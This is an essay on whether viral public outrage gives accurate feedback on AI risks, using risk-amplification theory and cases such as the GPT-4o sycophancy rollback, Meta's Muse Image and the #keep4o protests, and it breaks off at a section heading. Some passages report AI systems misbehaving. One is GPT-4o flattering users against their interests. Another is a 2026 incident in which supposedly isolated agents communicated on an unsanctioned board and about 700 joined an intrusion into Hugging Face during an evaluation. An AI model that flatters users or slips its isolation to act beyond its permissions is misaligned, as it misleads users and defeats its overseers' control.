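# Does viral public outrage improve or distort feedback on AI system risks?

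## Public backlash and the social amplification of risk

Viral backlash against an AI product is public anger that spreads quickly through reposts and news coverage. It usually starts when a few users show what a chatbot, image generator or other AI system did, and it can reach the company that built the system, the press and regulators within hours. Some complaints point to serious dangers that the company had overlooked. Others concern faults that are rare or harmless, and some dangers never provoke a complaint. Researchers have studied the same pattern in nuclear power, chemicals and medicine since the 1980s. They call it social amplification when social processes strengthen the signals about a risk and the response to it, and social attenuation when those processes weaken them.

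In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version was obsequious, and OpenAI withdrew it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. This fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company's tests before release had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. So the public caught a fault that the company's checks had let through. But the complaints could not show how many people had received harmful flattery or how it had affected them, because a fault that appears in one conversation in ten million can produce posts as angry as those about a common fault.

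### How a developer learns of harm

Public complaint is one of about six ways a developer can find out that a product does harm, and these ways differ in which harms they can reveal.

- Tests before release put set questions to a model and score the answers, or let experts try it by hand. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, lists benchmark tests, expert spot checks and safety checks in high-risk areas among OpenAI's steps. Tests mostly find what somebody thought to look for. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for a while, but they had not made it an explicit item in the hands-on testing.
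- Trials on a few users, which engineers call A/B tests, give a small group the new version and compare how people respond. They measure what users like over days, and flattery does well on that measure.
- Ratings come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. Developers also train models on them, so ratings can help to produce the fault that they ought to reveal. In its statement of April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.
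- Usage monitoring searches the logs of real conversations for signs of trouble. It comes with a total to divide by, which is a great advantage, but it cannot follow what a user does after closing the window.
- Formal reports reach the company, a regulator or an incident database through a form. Investigators can follow them up. Filling in a form takes effort, though, and many users do not know that one exists.
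- Public complaint needs no form and no category. Anyone can post about anything, including a problem that nobody at the company has a name for. The posts are not a sample of anything, and the most striking ones travel furthest.

The channels also interact. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the updated GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the user trial had gone well. The backlash therefore gave weight to a doubt that the company had already heard and set aside.

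### Hazard, risk and exposure

A hazard is something about a system that can cause harm, such as a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's delusions. Risk, in the technical sense, combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, usually by multiplying the two. If a fault has a one in 100,000 chance per conversation of costing the user $5,000, the expected loss is five cents a conversation. A fault that costs the user five cents in every conversation carries the same risk by this definition. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, objected that most people do not judge risk this way. People also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe.

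Exposure is the number of users, conversations or outputs in which the harm could have occurred. Without it, a count of cases cannot become a rate. Suppose that forty people post screenshots of the same fault. If the system held 10,000 conversations of the relevant kind, that is one failure in 250. If it held ten million, it is one in 250,000. (Both figures assume that every failure led to a post, which is never true.)

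A false alarm is a warning without a matching hazard, and a miss is a hazard without a warning. A complaint about a real hazard can still mislead, because the risk may be tiny. A genuine screenshot proves that a system can behave a certain way, but even a thousand screenshots don't show how often it does.

### From event to public alarm

Kasperson and colleagues worked at Clark University in Massachusetts and at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon. They wanted to know why some risks that experts rate as minor provoke intense concern and large social costs. Nuclear waste was on their minds: Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office helped to pay for the work. They proposed a framework with two stages, the transfer of information about a risk and the response of society to that information. (Critics dispute whether the word "amplification" implies that the public has got the risk wrong.)

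The chain begins with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak, the discovery of pollution or a report of harm. People receive signals about the event through their own experience or, much more often, through messages, which carry several kinds of meaning at once. A message about an air pollutant may contain a fact (a plant emits so many milligrams a day), an inference (this amount threatens health), a judgement (it exceeds the allowable level) and sometimes a symbol (such as "big business"). Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or deleting symbols might be the most powerful single way to strengthen or weaken a message.

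Messages about risk pass through amplification stations, which are people or groups that receive a message, alter it and pass it on. The 1988 list includes the scientist who assesses the risk, the institution that manages it, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, circles of friends and colleagues, and public agencies. Each station, like any ordinary recipient, lets through only a fraction of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it, checks it against what peers think and retells it, so the message can change both when it is received and when it is retold.

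The filtering can start with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. The public was very worried about food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source of exposure. From the start, the press and the public heard about cancer from contaminated food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

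In 1988 the typical station for amplifying risk was a newspaper or a broadcaster. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) added social media and noted that a message can now reach networks around the world in minutes. Because platforms' software promotes some posts and hides others, they also wondered how far amplification online is still "social". *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) examines the backlash against new terms of service on X and counts X itself among the stations that intensified the alarm. In this case, the company under attack also ran the platform on which the alarm spread.

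People who have no direct experience of a risk depend on information about it. Kasperson and colleagues named four attributes of that information that can strengthen people's reactions, one of which is volume. A large number of stories can raise concern whether or not they are accurate, partly because they revive memories of earlier failures and partly because they draw attention away from other issues. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) observed this shift in attention in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, which found that coverage of COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks in a sample of 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021.

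Dispute is another of the four. When experts argue in public, people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and official spokespersons lose credibility. Dramatization makes an event easier to remember and imagine, as the headline "Thousands Dead!" did after the Chernobyl accident. Symbolic connotation is what people associate with a word or image, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy or "dump" for a waste site. All four are plausible, but researchers have tested them less than one might expect for such a well-known list. According to the 2022 review, nobody had studied them in depth until Ram and Webler used them that year to analyse disputes over offshore wind farms.

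### How society responds

Kasperson and colleagues suggested several mechanisms that turn information about a risk into a response such as a boycott or a new law. People rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that make a complicated world manageable but sometimes introduce errors, and they use their own values to decide which risks matter. Social groups take up a risk as part of a wider conflict, and their members then tend to interpret new evidence to fit their side's position. People also avoid places or technologies that have become stigmatized.

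The remaining mechanism, signal value, matters most for new technology. An event's signal value is what it suggests about future dangers, apart from the harm it did itself. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because the public regards railways as familiar and well understood. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern even if it kills nobody, if people conclude that the operators do not understand or control the technology and that worse may follow. On this view, a strong reaction to a small event may be a guess, good or bad, about the system behind it rather than a mistake about the event itself.

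The behaviour of officials also has signal value. When a regulator or company official resigns on grounds of conscience, the public may infer that the managers are hiding something. Kasperson and colleagues include reassurance among their examples, because regulators who announce that a contaminant in the water poses a very low risk compared with other risks may seem not to care about the people who will be harmed.

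The response then has its own consequences, which the paper compares to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. These consequences include lost sales, lawsuits, higher insurance costs, new rules and distrust of a whole industry. In one case, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French rivals were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than a quarter.

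The standard example of amplification is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident released some radioactivity, but Kasperson and colleagues judged that the release was unlikely to kill anyone. During the accident, a report spread that a hydrogen bubble might explode within two days and blow the head off the reactor. The aftermath devastated the utility that owned the plant and brought stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power.

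It also affected the physical risk. Operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation, much as takeoff and landing are for aircraft. In a more recent example, when alarm about a vaccine leads people to refuse it, more of them and their neighbours catch the disease. Public pressure can also lower a risk by prompting monitoring, training or repairs that managers had put off. The framework leaves open which effect will prevail.

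Indoor radon is an example of attenuation. This naturally occurring radioactive gas seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Kasperson and colleagues listed it with smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxins (carcinogens from mould) in peanut butter as a serious, well-documented hazard that interests the public very little. Radon scores low on almost all of the four attributes. There is seldom an event to report, nobody is to blame for the gas, and breathing it in has no dramatic immediate effect. Kasperson and colleagues also pointed out that some attenuation is indispensable, because nobody could cope with daily life while attending to every risk. But people may fail to protect themselves from the risks they ignore.

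### An imagined chatbot failure

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a two-year-old, and the chatbot answers with an adult dose. The parent spots the mistake, gives the child nothing and posts a screenshot. This is a risk event even though nobody was harmed.

The screenshot conveys the fact that the chatbot gave this answer. The caption adds an inference (this will kill a child), a judgement (no company should be allowed to sell it) and a symbol (a photograph of the child's cot). The parent is already an amplification station, because the parent cropped out an earlier message that mentioned weighing 80 kilograms. A parenting account with a large following reposts the image without the line "luckily I noticed". The platform's software shows it to more people, and a newspaper calls a paediatrician.

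By evening, thousands of posts have appeared, but nearly all are about the same screenshot, so the volume is high while the evidence has not grown. One engineer asks the chatbot the same question and gets the right dose, but another gets the wrong one, which starts a dispute. A headline saying the chatbot "nearly killed" a toddler adds drama, and the story becomes symbolic when it is presented as a child against a technology company.

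Parents can easily picture the accident, so they judge it to be likely. Campaigners for stricter AI laws take up the case, and their opponents call the reaction a panic. Readers infer that the company does not know what its product will say, and many of them take its statement that such errors are "extremely rare" as indifference. A few schools and clinics stop using chatbots altogether, even chatbots that never answer medical questions.

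Two days later the company blocks all questions about doses, so parents can no longer get a wrong dose from this chatbot. Some will call a pharmacist instead and others will guess, so the number of children who receive a wrong dose could fall or rise. A state agency writes to three other companies.

Nobody in this sequence needed to know how many parents had asked about doses that week, or how many had received a wrong answer. Events could have unfolded the same way whether the error rate was one in fifty or one in five million. If the chatbot had instead recommended a dose too small to work, most parents would have seen only a fever that would not go down. They would have had no screenshot to post, and the public would have missed the hazard.

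### What studies of AI have found

Between 2007 and 2018, Twitter posts that presented AI as a risk were mostly about existential risk, the possibility that AI could end humanity. This image of AI became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, and it came from experts who took public positions rather than from actual disasters. In December 2014, for example, the BBC reported the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. In the framework's terms, the stations were amplifying the risk before there was much of an event to report. Alarm of this kind reflects what experts believe and provides very little information about how any product behaves. The pattern may not hold for later years, since the posts end well before hundreds of millions of people began using ChatGPT.

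Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, studied South Korean news and public comments after ChatGPT's arrival. They collected 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI from Naver, the country's largest news portal, published between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected 68,393 comments, drawn from the ten most-liked under each article, and used a language model to group the texts into topics by meaning. The articles were mainly about business topics such as corporate adoption, robots, semiconductors and share prices. The largest topic among the comments was the short selling of Korean shares, followed by the rivalry between iPhone and Galaxy phones. Much of what the public wrote under AI news was therefore not directly about the risks of AI.

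To compare worries, Kim and Jung then measured how similar each topic's wording was to the definitions of 22 known risks of generative AI. The score is a cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as two texts become closer in meaning, and they treated scores below 0.5 as not meaningful. They compared the results with the risks that weigh most in the Korean government's guidelines. The table shows every risk that ranked in the top five of at least one of the three lists, and a dash means the risk was outside that list's top five.

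| Risk | Score in news articles | Score in comments | Place in government guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.558 | 0.507 | – |
| Disruption of industries | 0.518 | 0.506 | – |
| Governance | 0.510 | 0.492 | – |
| Cybersecurity | 0.576 | – | – |
| Hallucination | 0.508 | – | 2nd |
| Job losses | – | 0.483 | – |
| Leakage of sensitive information | – | 0.482 | 1st |
| Privacy | – | – | 3rd |
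| Intellectual property | – | – | 4th |
| Bias | – | – | 5th |

Kim and Jung concluded that the press and the public rank the risks differently, and that the media had limited power to amplify them because topics that filled the news often did not carry over into the comments. This broad conclusion is credible, but the evidence is weak for the narrower claim that the public amplifies worry about misuse in particular. Misuse ranks first in the comments, but it scores lower there than in the news, and only two of the five values for comments reach Kim and Jung's own threshold. They acknowledged that they had no objective measure of amplification, and that comments under news stories follow the agenda of the news. Their data did not include posts that users write unprompted, which is where a viral complaint begins.

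In *Where Risk Travels*, Yao and Xi (2026) surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to state falsehoods as fact. Users who perceived more hallucination also tended to perceive more media hype about it, which was associated in turn with seeing a higher risk and being more willing to share information, but not with being more willing to verify it. If this holds beyond the survey, worry increases the number of messages about a fault without making them more accurate, so that number becomes a less reliable measure of the fault. The data are associations among people's own answers, so they cannot establish causation, and people who say they intend to share information may not do so.

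An experiment can give better evidence of cause. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, randomly assigned 491 people in China to read different descriptions of an AI system for health questions. Some descriptions stressed convenience and practical value, while others covered wrong answers, missed warning signs and the harm of relying on the system too much. Reading about the dangers clearly raised perceived risk, and accounted for about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk that the other experimental factors left unexplained. On average, it didn't change people's attitude to the system or their intention to use it.

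Reports from earlier users mattered more for those two outcomes. The most favourable attitudes came from people who had read about the dangers and then learned that a specialised medical model had done better than expected. A single text about an imaginary product is a poor substitute for a viral scandal, and the participants never used the system. Still, the result shows that people can come to see a product as riskier and remain just as willing to use it, a distinction that the word "amplification" tends to blur. Steady use therefore does not prove that a warning failed to get through or that the public is unconcerned.

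### Description and prediction

OpenAI could not have used any of these studies to predict which of GPT-4o's faults would cause an uproar. The framework was not designed for such predictions. In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues wrote that its ability to predict public responses to new risks would have to await "the test of time". In a 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues still called it a conceptual framework, not a theory, and described it as not predictive. It is useful for organizing what is known about a case and suggesting hypotheses to test.

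Amplification is hard to measure. Bryce and colleagues noted that the field lacks plain criteria for judging whether it has occurred. Many researchers count articles or reposts instead. But *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites Wardman and Löfstedt's caution that wide circulation need not mean greater amplification. A post can reach millions of people without changing their view of the risk. Hindsight also makes amplification hard to study. It is easy to find drama, symbols and a dispute after an uproar, but most faults that caused no uproar never enter anyone's data set, so nobody can say how often the same features were present without causing one.

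Researchers also cannot use the framework to distinguish a proportionate response from a disproportionate one. In a study of the American opioid crisis that Kasperson and colleagues reviewed in 2022, Cantor and colleagues used the framework to trace how the public response stayed muted before 2011 while warning signs multiplied, and how media attention and demands for accountability grew afterwards. They could not use it to determine whether society's response in either period was appropriate to the danger.

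## Is public outrage an error or a judgement about values?

Judging whether a public response is appropriate requires a standard, and the people who study public alarm have never agreed on one. A company that calls a backlash overblown assumes that some smaller amount of anger would have been right. Some researchers base that amount on expected deaths, injuries and losses. Others argue that people are angry about things those numbers leave out, such as whether anyone asked their permission. Which standard a company accepts affects its response, because it will try to inform critics it thinks are mistaken, but if it thinks they object to its conduct, it has to defend that conduct or change it.

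### The missing standard

The difficulty goes back to the founding paper on social amplification, and it has four steps.

1. Anyone who says that society has exaggerated a risk, or played it down, compares the response with the real size of the risk.
2. Kasperson and colleagues denied in 1988 that there is a "true" risk to set against a "distorted" one made by society. In their view, the flow of information and the public's response help to determine how large a risk is.
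3. Yet they set out to explain why "relatively minor" risks cause great concern, and they warned of harm from the "underestimation" of hazards such as radon. Both descriptions assume that a risk has a size, which they took from technical experts.
4. So either the experts' estimate is the standard, and a response can be distorted after all, or it is not, and nobody can say which risks society has amplified.

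Kasperson and colleagues called these risks minor "as assessed by technical experts", so "amplification" could mean only that the public and experts assess a risk differently, without implying which group is wrong. That reading makes the paper consistent, but a company cannot tell from this difference whether to repair its product or reassure its users.

In one passage, Kasperson and colleagues sided with the public. They called social amplification a "corrective mechanism" that brings the technical estimate closer to the full risk, because conventional analysis counts direct harm but leaves out the indirect effects that follow. This argument is circular, since many of those effects occur only because people were alarmed. For example, a false rumour about a chatbot could ruin the company that made it, which would be a real loss even though the rumour was false.

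The sociologist Arie Rip raised the best-known objection in the same year, in an article on whether social amplification of risk should be counteracted. According to the James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, Rip asked whether users of the framework were making value judgements or describing an objective miscalculation. Anyone who tries to counteract amplification needs to know the right level of concern and have the authority to decide it for others. A toxicologist may be able to estimate how many people in a town a factory will make ill, but that skill doesn't entitle the toxicologist to decide how many illnesses the town should accept.

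The Hutton essay also separates two meanings of amplification, a louder message and a larger danger. Researchers who count mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter are measuring loudness, and their counts can't show how many mentions would be too many. Attention can make a danger larger, for instance when a viral post explains how to get round a chatbot's safeguards and thousands of readers try it. A danger can also grow when it gets little attention. People came to agree that the danger at Grenfell Tower in London had received too little attention only after the fire.

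Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, responded to the problem by dropping the standard. They treat amplification as something people attribute to one another to explain why their reactions differ. For example, a company says its users are exaggerating, the users say the company is playing the danger down, and the researcher studies both accusations without ruling on either. Kasperson and colleagues presented this approach in 2022 as a reply to the framework's critics.

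Treating public outrage as a judgement about values works well for describing a quarrel, but it is not enough for people who manage risks. Busby (2012) noted that policymakers dealing with livestock disease want to prevent a needless boycott and also to stop the industry from underestimating a risk and neglecting its precautions. They cannot pursue either aim without some view of how large the risk is. The Hutton essay ends with a refusal to tell passengers on a storm-battered cruise ship that they were wrong to compare it to the Titanic. That seems fair as a response to their fear, but if a passenger had also claimed that such ships often sink, shipping records could have settled whether that was true.

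### Sunstein and the neglect of probability

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, makes the strongest case for treating public alarm as error. He argues that when a bad outcome is vivid, people react to the outcome and hardly notice how likely it is. His article *Probability Neglect* (2002) draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10, so people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

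A screenshot of a chatbot praising someone's plan to stop taking medication is more like the shock than the $20, and it doesn't show what percentage of the chatbot's replies are like this. The problem gets worse when people also judge how common a danger is by how often they hear about it, which Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call an availability cascade.

Sunstein concludes that democratic governments should respond to citizens' values but not to their blunders, and that expert agencies should weigh costs and benefits. To do this, analysts combine the best scientific estimate of a danger with the amount people seem willing to pay to avoid it. They derive that amount from surveys or from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs.

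But people can demand restrictions on a product without making a factual mistake. Someone may know that a harm affects one user in a million and still want the product banned, because the product seems worthless or the harm seems vile. To separate values from errors, Sunstein would have to know which policies people would favour if they had the facts right, and nobody can observe that directly. Surveys of willingness to pay are a poor substitute, because they are open to the same biases that worry Sunstein, and analysts often discard the answers of people who refuse to put a price on the harm. The approach also assumes that experts have estimated the risk, which they have seldom done for a newly released AI feature.

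### Slovic and what expected deaths leave out

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who co-wrote the 1988 paper, agrees that people use mental shortcuts that can mislead them, but he doubts that their disagreement with experts comes mainly from miscalculation. His paper *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes surveys in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths a year. Lay people could also estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when asked, but their judgements of risk depended more on other factors, such as whether a technology could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations.

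Kasperson and colleagues wrote that technical analysis also neglects fairness, including fairness to later generations, particular places and vulnerable groups. They observed that the wider consequences of an accident often depend less on the injuries than on factors such as whether there was someone to blame and whether the process seemed fair.

Suppose two companies each release an AI feature that causes an average loss of five cents per user. One explains the danger and lets users switch the feature on, while the other switches it on for everybody and says nothing. Although the expected loss is the same, most people would object more strongly to the second company, and they could give a good reason.

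Slovic's list nevertheless mixes considerations that deserve different treatment. Consent and fairness are reasons to object to a risk, and an outsider can check whether a company asked its users for consent. Dread may only describe how someone feels, and a sense of control can be mistaken, as when a driver feels safer than the passenger in the next seat. Some errors are hard to defend as value judgements. When researchers tell people that an unfamiliar technology is very risky, people tend to conclude that it has few benefits, although they have heard nothing about them.

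### Kahan and cultural conflict

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, objects that Sunstein is wrong about who disagrees with whom. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, groups within the public disagree with each other about climate change, gun control, nuclear power and the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Mental shortcuts alone do not explain why the same people so often end up on the same side.

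Kahan argues that people judge a risk partly by what a restriction would mean for their idea of a good society. People who favour free markets and established authority tend to see industry as safe, because regulating it would imply that markets and business leaders had failed, while those who distrust inequality and commerce tend to see it as dangerous.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues asked participants to work out what a small table of numbers showed. When the numbers were about a cream for skin rashes, people with better mathematical skills did better, whatever their politics. When a similar table was about gun control and crime, those skills helped mainly if the right answer suited the person's political side. More careful reasoning can therefore widen a disagreement, and a company that answers its critics with better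 statistics may persuade only the people who already trusted it.

Kahan and Slovic (2006) concluded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing public perceptions as failures of reasoning. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticised Sunstein's programme in *Fear of Democracy*, but suggested that its best defence might be that expert analysis keeps the law out of a divisive contest over whose way of life it should endorse.

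A simpler objection is that a belief can be rooted in someone's culture and still be false. People may have cultural reasons to hope that crime fell in the cities that passed a gun law, but those reasons do not change whether it did. Some risks, such as artificial sweeteners and radiation from mobile phones, also do not divide Americans along cultural lines. On such subjects, people who know more science are more likely to agree with the experts.

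### Sandman's formula

Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, has argued since the 1980s that risk equals hazard plus outrage. His "hazard" is roughly what experts call risk. "Outrage" depends on factors such as whether people chose the risk, whether it is fair, who controls it and whether those in charge listen. Sandman says experts focus on hazard, the public focuses mostly on outrage, and hazard and outrage are only weakly related. When the hazard is small but people are furious, he advises companies to admit their faults and share control before citing probabilities.

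This is often good advice, but the formula can't be used as arithmetic, because hazard and outrage have no common unit. Taken literally, it would also mean that a dangerous product became less risky as soon as people calmed down, even if the company had only apologized and left the fault in place. Sandman replies that when people are calm about a serious hazard, the communicator's job is to make them more upset. But someone has to measure the hazard on its own to know when that is necessary, so it makes more sense to record the two separately than to add them up.

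### Is the anger a moral panic?

In November 2026, Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental effects of AI, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix argued in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that public discussion of AI can resemble a moral panic, an outbreak of outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1972 account of moral panics. In a typical panic, the media exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn the culprits as a threat to society, and experts offer diagnoses. The authorities then introduce measures that often outlast the panic. The culprits, whom Cohen called folk devils, usually belong to a marginal group and draw attention away from deeper problems.

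Luccioni and LaCroix think that AI companies contribute to the present panic. When the head of a laboratory warns that AI could destroy civilisation, the warning also advertises how powerful the laboratory's products are and draws attention away from energy use, working conditions and copyright. It can also justify licensing rules that large companies can afford to follow more easily than small ones. The vague term "AI" adds to the panic, because anger at a chatbot, a surveillance camera and a data centre can merge into fear of a single, almost living thing.

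They do not dismiss all public anger. They describe strikes, copyright lawsuits and campaigns against data centres as direct reactions to material problems. They also call opposition to data centres one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 US midterm elections, which suggests that at least this dispute does not follow the party divisions one might expect from Kahan's theory.

Luccioni and LaCroix define a panic as outrage that exceeds the objective harm, so someone must measure the harm before calling the outrage a panic. They argue that early fears of isolation from AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, are often exaggerated. Their evidence is a study by Novozhilova, Vu and Katz that compared users with non-users. Because people choose whether to use a companion, such a comparison cannot easily separate the product's effect from differences that already existed.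 The fears may be exaggerated for the typical user, but an average can hide a small number of cases of severe harm. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention the lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and contributed to suicides and a homicide.

Luccioni and LaCroix report an estimate that AI generated or helped to write 35% of new websites, so the belief that such text is widespread has a factual basis. Accusations against particular writers are much less reliable. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that seven detection programs wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers. Some authors have lost book deals or jobs because they were suspected of using AI, and Luccioni and LaCroix write that Black and other nonwhite authors have suffered disproportionately. This case fits Cohen's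 original model, in which the target is a marginal group of people, better than Luccioni and LaCroix's revised model, in which the target is a fictional machine.

A third case weakens Luccioni and LaCroix's contrast between speculative and real dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failures look like quirks of the technology. They are right that the company remains responsible. But the incident was also a documented failure of control. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

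The claim that companies drive the panic has some support. Executives have issued many such warnings, and Twitter posts about AI risk did follow experts' public statements between 2007 and 2018. But the companies disagree with one another. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave an interview in September 2026 that the *New York Times* published under a headline about AI alarmism having gone too far. Thousands of researchers and policymakers have also signed open letters calling for a pause or a halt. Luccioni and LaCroix show that some companies could profit from fear, but they do not measure how much of the public's fear those companies caused, and a warning that benefits a company can still be correct.

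### Two hard cases

In July 2026 Meta introduced Muse Image, a feature that let people make images from strangers' public Instagram photos. It withdrew the feature within three days because of objections about consent. Three days is too short to find out how many of the images humiliated someone or helped someone commit fraud, so there would have been almost no data for a cost-benefit analysis.

That gap hardly mattered for the consent objection. The feature worked by using strangers' photos without asking, so nobody had to estimate how often this happened. A description of the feature was enough evidence, whereas a claim that it caused widespread harassment would have needed a count of cases. Slovic's account fits this case best, because the people in the photos had not chosen the risk, had little control over it and got nothing in return.

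Sunstein could still ask how many Instagram users shared the objection. Some may have thought that posting a photo publicly means accepting what others do with it, and angry posts don't show how many users held each view. The outrage also didn't settle what Meta should do. Meta could have kept the feature for people who opted in, which would have answered the objection about consent but left those people at some risk of abuse.

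The #keep4o protests are harder to classify, because the public was defending the product. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Critics had long accused GPT-4o of flattering users, even after OpenAI withdrew a notoriously flattering update that April. Many users were still distraught to lose it, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some users had built their work around the model, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice was a key trigger in turning private disappointment into a collective protest about users' rights.

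In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that the earlier feedback had helped shape the personality of its newer models. The percentage somewhat understates demand, since only paying users could select the model. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would still be 100,000 people.

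The protesters knew what the model did for them, but they had no way of knowing how often it harmed other people. Sunstein worries about fear magnifying a danger, but affection for a model can also hide one. Slovic would give more weight to the fact that adults had chosen this model and the company took that choice away. In terms of Sandman's formula, restoring GPT-4o reduced the outrage but brought back whatever hazard the model posed. The moral panic argument explains little here, since these users were not afraid of the technology. Kahan's argument might explain the protest if its supporters and critics held different worldviews, but the posts alone are not enough to establish that.

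A developer guided only by public anger would have withdrawn a flattering model in April 2025 and restored a model criticised for flattery that August. Both groups of users could have been telling the truth about their own experience. The August protest was good evidence that abruptly removing a product hurts people who depend on it, but it did little to establish that the product was safe.

### Three tests for outrage as feedback

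Most outrage contains both a claim about facts and a judgement about values, so asking whether it is accurate as a whole reveals little. Its usefulness as feedback on risk depends on three narrower tests.

The first test is detection, which outrage passes if it leads someone to a real hazard that the company or regulator had missed or set aside. A single example that engineers can reproduce may be enough, even if the person who posted it was wrong about everything else.

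The second test is whether the loudest complaints concern the harms that happen most often or do the most damage. Nobody can check this without figures on exposure. This test also depends on values, because no measurement can settle whether an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot is worse than losing $500. Whoever ranks the harms should say how they weighed them, so that others can disagree with the weights without disputing the counts.

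The last test is whether the remedy people demand would reduce the harm without causing greater harm elsewhere. Outrage can pass one test and fail the others. For example, users may discover a real fault, greatly overestimate how common it is, and then demand a ban that drives people to a worse product.

Objections about rights and consent are a separate kind of information. A company can assess them by asking whom a feature affects, whether those people agreed to it, and whether the law or the company's own promises gave them a say. The number of people affected still matters, but a low rate of injury does not resolve the objection. Even if Meta had shown that no one had used Muse Image to harass or deceive anyone, it would still have had to explain why it had not asked the people in the photos for permission.

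## Why some complaints about AI systems go viral

The number of angry posts about a chatbot depends on more than what the chatbot did, though companies often judge a complaint by how many people repeat it. The first person to complain chooses how angrily to word the post, other people choose whether to share it, the platform's software selects who sees it, and readers form an impression of how angry everyone is. Researchers have studied each step, mostly using American political posts on Twitter (renamed X in 2023).

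### How likes change what people write

Suppose an AI coding assistant deletes a user's files. The user could post a dry description of the fault or call the company's managers crooks. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), tested whether likes and shares make the angrier version more likely. They used 26,000 tweets from five public controversies to train software to recognise moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at what someone sees as a moral wrong. They then analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The others had tweeted about United Airlines after a video of a passenger being forcibly removed from an overbooked plane went viral in 2017.

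When a person's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. This estimate controls for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets got. The effect is small, and it was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so multiplying it by the number of days someone has had an account would be a mistake.

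Because these data could not prove that likes caused the outrage, Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 240 people. Participants scrolled through twelve tweets from an invented network, then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. They increasingly chose whichever kind earned more likes, whether outraged or neutral. People who had just seen a mostly outraged feed also tended to choose outrage on their first try, before they had received any likes. The experiments show that people can learn which tone earns more likes, but because participants were told to collect likes, they don't show how much people care about likes when something has really upset them.

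The tone of a complaint therefore depends partly on where its author posts it. The same deleted files might lead to a polite bug report in a programmers' forum and an accusation of fraud in a group that already despises AI companies. Counting all posts about a scandal can also overstate the number of outraged ones. Only about a fifth of the 2,500 tweets about United that Brady and colleagues used as training examples contained outrage.

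### What people pass on

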